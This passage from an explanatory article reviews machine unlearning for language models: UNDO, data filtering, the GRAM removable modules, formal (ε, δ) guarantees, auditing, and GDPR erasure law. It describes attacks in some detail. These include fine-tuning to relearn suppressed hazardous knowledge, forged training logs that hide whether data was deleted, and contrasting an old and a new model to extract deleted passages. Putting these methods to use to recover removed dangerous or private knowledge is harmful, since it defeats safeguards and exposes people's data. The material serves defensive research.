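$\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\alpha=0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives some noise. The damaged model then relearns its useful abilities by imitating the undamaged one. More damage destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more computing to repair, so the developer can choose how to balance durability against computing.

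At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute. This is still far more than ordinary unlearning, which takes minutes or hours. UNDO saves more on labeling. Perfect filtering requires a label for every document, whereas UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, or 100 million tokens in a corpus of a trillion.

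The main experiments differ greatly from the usual problem. The models were tiny, and half of the language model's training text was Korean, whereas hazardous biology makes up a small part of a real corpus and overlaps with useful biology. UNDO also improved resistance on WMDP. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could unlearn the unwanted material first at little extra cost.

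### Keeping the knowledge out of the main weights

Data filtering avoids unlearning by removing unwanted text before pretraining. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the filtered model was the standard against which the other methods were judged. An attacker can still teach a filtered model the missing subject, but has to supply the training data and compute.

Modern training datasets are so large that filtering them accurately is difficult, and the choice of what to filter is final for that model. A company that wanted one version with advanced virology for approved laboratories and one without it for the public would have to train two models. Filtering also cannot satisfy a deletion request that arrives after training.

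Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method meant to get several filtered models from one training run, which the company developed with the firm AE Studio. Anthropic had earlier filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data, and had used selective gradient masking (December 2025) to confine dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful purposes, to a removable part of the weights.

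GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. General text trains the network in the usual way. When a virology text arrives, the model uses its general knowledge to predict the next token, but only the virology module learns from the result. If $\theta$ stands for the general weights and $\phi_v$ for those of the virology module, the update is

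$$\theta\leftarrow\theta,\qquad \phi_v\leftarrow\phi_v-\eta\,\nabla_{\phi_v}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi_v)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The gradient, which tells training how to change each weight, thus reaches only the module. Virology builds up there instead of spreading through the network, and the developer can later delete the module's neurons along with whatever they add to the residual stream.

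GRAM decides where knowledge will be stored before the model learns it. Other methods search a finished model for the neurons that hold a fact, but one neuron may hold knowledge of both a hacking tool and the Gospel of John. With GRAM, the developer still has to recognise virology texts during training, and any it misses will train the general weights, as they would if they slipped through a filter.

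Anthropic and AE Studio first trained a model on children's stories sorted by topic, with a module for each topic. Removing a module gave almost the same performance as training a separate model without that topic. They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data would have, without harming general performance.

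When the researchers trained the model on a small amount of malicious data, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while knowledge suppressed with an ordinary unlearning method came back easily. Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of training steps or tokens used in this attack, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how much training an attacker would need.

The researchers also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and getting around the protection became relatively harder as the models grew. But 5 billion parameters is small for a commercial model, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of whether someone could use them to carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic also warns that some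 sensitive abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate.

### Who holds the modules

GRAM makes forgetting reversible by design. A company could keep the virology module and restore the knowledge for a vetted laboratory by switching it on, while everyone else uses the model without the module. An attacker who has only the reduced model should find the knowledge about as hard to get as from a model trained on filtered data.

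A planted trigger also gives selected people access, but it leaves the knowledge in the weights that everyone receives, so relearning might recover it. With GRAM, the developer can publish the general weights and withhold the module. Security then depends on who has copies of the module and how well they guard them. If the module leaked, anyone with the published model could add it back, and the developer could not recall either part. An outside auditor who tests only the published weights would learn nothing about any remaining copies of the module.

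Destroying every copy of the module would make the choice permanent. That might suit a developer who never wants a model to know a subject, but it would give up GRAM's flexible access. GRAM also suits broad subjects known in advance better than privacy requests. Someone who asks for erasure after training will rarely have a module for their data alone, and keeping that data in a detached module would not erase it.

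The table sets each method beside the most demanding relearning test reported for it.

| Method | When the developer applies it | Strongest relearning attack | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | After training | 1,000 steps on 40 forgotten questions, then a test on 60 others; separately, 600 steps on the retain set | 9 of 60 correct; the default version regained 23% from the retain set, the longer one 3% | About 15 minutes on two graphics processors for the default version |
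| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | After training | 100 passes over 80% of the forgotten WMDP facts | 31.6% on security and 26.4% on biology, where guessing scores 25% | About half a point of general knowledge |
| BLADE | After training | One pass over the forget set | Weakens; no test on held-out facts | 1.5 to 2 times the training time of most rivals, with less memory |
| Unlearning, then distillation | After unlearning, in a new model | Relearning on the forget set at several learning rates | Close to a filtered model in some cases | Training a new model |
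| UNDO | After unlearning, in a damaged copy | Relearning on the forget set | Matches a filtered model at its strongest setting | 60% to 80% of retraining |
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | 500 steps on the forget set | Slow relearning; the standard for the other methods | Labels for all training text, and one training run per version |
| GRAM | During pretraining | Training on a small amount of malicious data, budget not stated | About as resistant as filtering | One training run, extra neurons and sorted training text |

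## What a guarantee of removal would require

Some unlearning methods withstand relearning, but that is only one kind of attack, and nobody can rule out a better one that would succeed. A mathematical guarantee would also cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Researchers have worked out what such a guarantee should state and have proved it for simple models, but their proofs rest on assumptions that don't hold for large language models. Even retraining a model perfectly from scratch without the deleted material leaves ways to recover it.

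### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the forget set. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the data, so two retraining runs produce different models. An exact method must therefore produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

Retraining from scratch meets this standard by definition. SISA, an exact method that takes less compute, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. With ten parts, deleting a document means retraining only one of the ten models. But each model learns from only a tenth of the text, which is a serious handicap for a language model. The developer also has to plan the split before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can apply such a method to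 a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Llama 3 405B.

### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Approximate unlearning only has to come close to retraining. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) gives a standard definition of how close:

$$\Pr\big[U(A(D),M)\in T\big]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big[A(D\setminus M)\in T\big]+\delta$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $M$ the forget set, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. $T$ is any set of possible models. The same inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped.

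Suppose an attacker wants a patient's diagnosis, and let $T$ be the set of models that reveal it under a given attack. A retrained model might reveal it 10% of the time, because the diagnosis is common and easy to guess. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the attack can succeed on an unlearned model at most $10\%\times e^{0.1}=11.05\%$ of the time. The swapped inequality sets a lower limit of 9.05%.

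The guarantee is powerful because $T$ can be any set. For any attack on the unlearned model, including training it further or altering its activations, $T$ can be the set of models on which the attack works, so the same limit applies to that set.

The guarantee weakens as $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ grow. Raising $\delta$ to 0.01 raises the limit in the example to 12.05%. It also means that an unlearned model could, up to 1% of the time, output something a retrained model never would. With $\varepsilon=3$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 20, so the limit becomes about 200% and rules nothing out.

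*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) reserves the word "certified" for approximate methods that come with such a proof. NPO and RMU don't.

Definitions also differ in what they compare. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses a definition that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set and then put through the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. A procedure that replaced every model with the same meaningless weights would satisfy this definition perfectly, because the two models would be identical. A developer who relies on this definition therefore has to show separately that the model still works.

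### Which assumptions language models break

An algorithm called D2D, which *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes, shows where a proof gets its strength. The developer continues training on the retained data until the gradient, the slope of the loss, has length at most $\Delta$. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is at least $\lambda$ everywhere. The weights must then lie within $\Delta/\lambda$ of the single lowest point. A retrained model that meets the same stopping rule lies equally close, so the two differ by at most $2\Delta/\lambda$. The developer hides that difference by adding random noise to every weight, with standard deviation

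$$\sigma=\frac{2\Delta}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

A language model's loss has many low points instead of one, and two training runs can end far apart, so there is no positive $\lambda$ to put into the formula. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the required noise grows without limit.

Removal is harder to guarantee in larger models. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation 3.4 times the largest possible distance between the two models. Over eight billion weights, the total noise would be about 300,000 times as large as the distance it is meant to hide. A developer could reduce both the noise and the distance by training until the gradient almost vanishes, but language-model training normally stops well before that.

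Some newer proofs don't require the loss to be bowl-shaped. According to the survey *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026), they usually rely on fine-tuning with added noise, and some also estimate the curvature of the loss. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* notes that these proofs often assume bounded gradients or smoothness, which means a limit on how abruptly the slope can change. A developer would have to establish such limits for a network with billions of weights. Bogen and colleagues warn that if the real training run departs from the assumptions, the guarantee is lost, even though the method may still do well in tests.

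The definition also requires a list of training examples, which a developer can draw up for a deletion request but not for a capability such as virology. A certificate for one newspaper article would not cover ten others that quote it, because the retrained model would still have been trained on those.

### Whether anyone can check

Suppose a developer claims to have retrained a model and hands over the weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the weights cannot show whether this is true. Their argument runs as follows:

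1. Training changes the weights in steps, each based on a small batch of examples. A model could have come from a given data set if there is a log of weights and batches in which an auditor can reproduce every step.
2. The auditor must accept small differences, because computers round numbers in slightly different ways.
3. A step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have almost the same average.
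4. The developer can therefore go through the real log and replace each batch containing the deleted record with one that lacks it. All the weights stay the same.

With a forged training log, the same weights have one valid history that includes the record and another that doesn't. A developer could leave the model unchanged and present the forged log as evidence that it was retrained without the record.

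The third premise rests on a standard inequality. If single examples have gradients with total variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ examples lies more than a distance $r$ from the overall mean with probability at most $\sigma^2/(br^2)$. With $\sigma^2=1$, $r=0.1$ and $b=1{,}000$, this bound is 10%. At least nine in ten batches therefore have an average gradient within 0.1 of the mean, and any two of those averages are within 0.2 of each other. The averages tend to be closer together when the batches are larger.

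Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the chosen image and kept the batch that most closely reproduced the original step. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one in a million. They forged single steps rather than whole training runs, and they proved that forgeable data sets exist but did not show how to recognise one.

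Later work disputes how practical the forgery is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that forged steps often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger than those from honest rounding, so an auditor with a strict tolerance would catch them. It also cites Baluta and colleagues, who would accept no error at all because the same floating-point operations always give the same result. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a random search has almost no chance of finding a suitable replacement unless someone has engineered the data for the purpose, as a dishonest developer might.

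These replies support audits that use a complete log. An auditor who has only the final weights cannot repeat the logged steps, so the original conclusion still holds in that case. But that conclusion concerns a model's history rather than its contents, so if the model gives even one correct answer it could not have guessed, the information has not been removed, whatever the log shows.

An (ε, δ) theorem doesn't solve the problem either, because it describes how likely a procedure is to produce different models over many runs, and an auditor cannot tell from one finished model which procedure produced it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors also have to check that the developer ran the certified procedure.

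*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses cryptography to let a server prove that it carried out the stated computation and that the deleted record is no longer in the training set. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and also aims to resist forging. Thudi and colleagues had cautioned that a proof of computation alone would not stop a developer from computing with forged batches, so auditors would also need to control where the data came from. They expected the checking to take more resources than ordinary users have and suggested that a trusted regulator do it.

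Such a proof shows only that the server ran the unlearning procedure correctly. The 2022 protocol works for both retraining and amnesiac unlearning, which records how each batch changed the weights and later subtracts the changes made by deleted data. The subtraction doesn't correct later training steps, which started from weights that the deleted data had already influenced. The model could therefore still retain some of the deleted information even if the proof is valid.

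### What the old model gives away

Retraining protects a deleted record from someone who sees only the new model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, studied an attacker who also has the old model. This attacker may have saved an open-weight model before the deletion, or recorded a hosted model's token probabilities.

The two models differ mainly because of the deleted text, so their disagreements point to it. The attacker supplies the start of a passage and scores each possible next token by

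$$\log p_{\text{new}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}})$$

with $w$ greater than 1. Suppose the old model continues a patient's record with "diabetes" at 40% and "asthma" at 30%, while the new one gives 40% and 5%. The old model alone would answer "diabetes". With $w=2$, the score becomes the logarithm of $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$. That ratio is 0.4 for diabetes and 1.8 for asthma, so the attacker picks asthma, the word that lost most of its probability when the record was deleted. The attack ignores tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely, which keeps the text readable.

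Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on several data sets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The table gives the percentage of deleted passages that the attacker completed word for word:

| Data and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| BBC news, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
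| TOFU authors, Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

On invented medical records, the new model alone gave nothing away, the old one completed 14% and the pair completed 21%.

Retraining protected the deleted text from attackers who didn't have the old model (first column). With Llama, an attacker who had the old model could already extract most of what they recovered from the news articles, and the deletion added five points. With Phi-1.5, the deletion more than doubled the amount recovered. The deletion helped the attacker most when the old model had memorised the text only moderately well.

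The setting favours the attacker in some ways. For news and biology, the attacker already had the first half of each sentence. Wu and colleagues also picked $w$ by its results on the deleted text, which a real attacker could not do. The models are small and date from 2023, and Wu and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, not the original training.

The (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't rule out this attack, because it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, not with the original. Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted weakened the attack only slightly. Adding enough noise during retraining removed most of the attacker's gain, but the model then did barely better on the retained text than before any fine-tuning. A developer who stops offering the original model still can't recall copies that others already have.

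### Knowledge from the prompt and from what remains

A user can also restore missing knowledge by explaining it in the prompt, because language models can learn from definitions and examples given there, an ability called in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model from which all knowledge of tigers has been removed. The model still has the concept of a cat, as well as the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs to describe a zebra. A user can therefore define a tiger as a big striped cat and then ask about tigers. Removing "striped" as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

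This is dangerous when a short, harmless definition lets the model work out the rest, which becomes more likely as models reason better. A user who has to write out everything the model forgot gains little. Shumailov and colleagues' argument is conceptual, without experiments, and they apply it to banned capabilities, not to privacy. They conclude that developers will still need to filter prompts and answers, though they expect filters to have limits too.

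Sometimes the user doesn't need to supply anything. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. These included people's holiday photographs from Disney World, and the model can draw something very like Mickey Mouse. In their privacy example, a model has never seen a certain person's records but has learned from many similar people. A user who gives it that person's address and background may get a correct guess about the person's health.

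None of this is recovery in the strict sense, since a model retrained without the removed data would do the same. A model could satisfy the (ε, δ) definition with ε and δ both zero and still explain the subject it was meant to forget.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), requires organisations to act on a valid request "without undue delay". *Right of deletion*, a page from the Spanish tax authority (Agencia Tributaria), lists grounds for a request. They include that the data are no longer needed, or that the person has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. The exceptions listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, research and legal claims.

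That much is settled, and it clearly covers a person's record in a stored training data file. Whether it also covers the weights of a model trained on that file is "still very much up for debate", according to Bogen and colleagues.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed part of this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator (National Law Review, *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, 2024). In the board's view, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous (A&O Shearman, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*). The board considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by querying it (Privacy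 Laws & Business, *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*).

Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models* explains that if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, using the model may also be unlawful unless the developer has made it anonymous. Regulators can respond with fines, temporary limits or an order to erase the unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman. The board lets regulators decide case by case, and its opinion doesn't have the force of a court ruling.

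Lawyers and computer scientists still disagree about whether suppression could satisfy an erasure request. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* holds that methods without formal guarantees fall short of the right to be forgotten. A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which Bogen and colleagues discuss, suggests that suppression could be enough. The court required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, with measures that would at least "seriously discourage" them from finding the pages, but did not necessarily require it to delete the stored information. The comparison is limited because a search engine mostly points to pages that other people publish, while a developer distributes the model itself.

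### What a developer could claim

The weakest useful claim is that an unlearned model rarely reveals the forgotten material in everyday use. To support it, a developer needs a large random sample of realistic questions, including reworded ones and follow-ups, and a comparison model that never had the knowledge. To claim less than one leak in 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 answers without a leak. This claim doesn't cover anyone who searches for a prompt that extracts the material or trains the model further.

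A developer who expects attackers could claim that the model resists attacks within a stated budget. The budget has to specify the attacker's access, data, computing power and number of attempts, and whether the attacker may alter the weights. Independent testers should use the full budget, search for the most effective attack settings and test the model on held-out facts. They should run the same attack on a retrained or filtered model as a control, and on a weakly unlearned one to confirm that the attack works. A provider that sells fine-tuning can limit its customers to such a budget, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't.

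To claim that unlearning is equivalent to retraining, a developer needs either an exact procedure or an (ε, δ) theorem with small, published values and assumptions that someone has checked for that particular model. The developer also needs an audit or a cryptographic proof that it ran the procedure, and a complete list of the deleted records and their copies. Failed attacks are not enough, however many there are. For a language model trained in the ordinary way, retraining is the only method that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions. The claim would still cover only the new model, not copies of the old one or what the new one can infer.

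The EDPB's test for anonymity depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data, so evidence from well-designed attacks would be relevant. If a court decided that Article 17 of the GDPR requires developers to remove a person's data from the weights themselves, that evidence might not be enough, and the developer would need to show something closer to equivalence with a model trained without the data.
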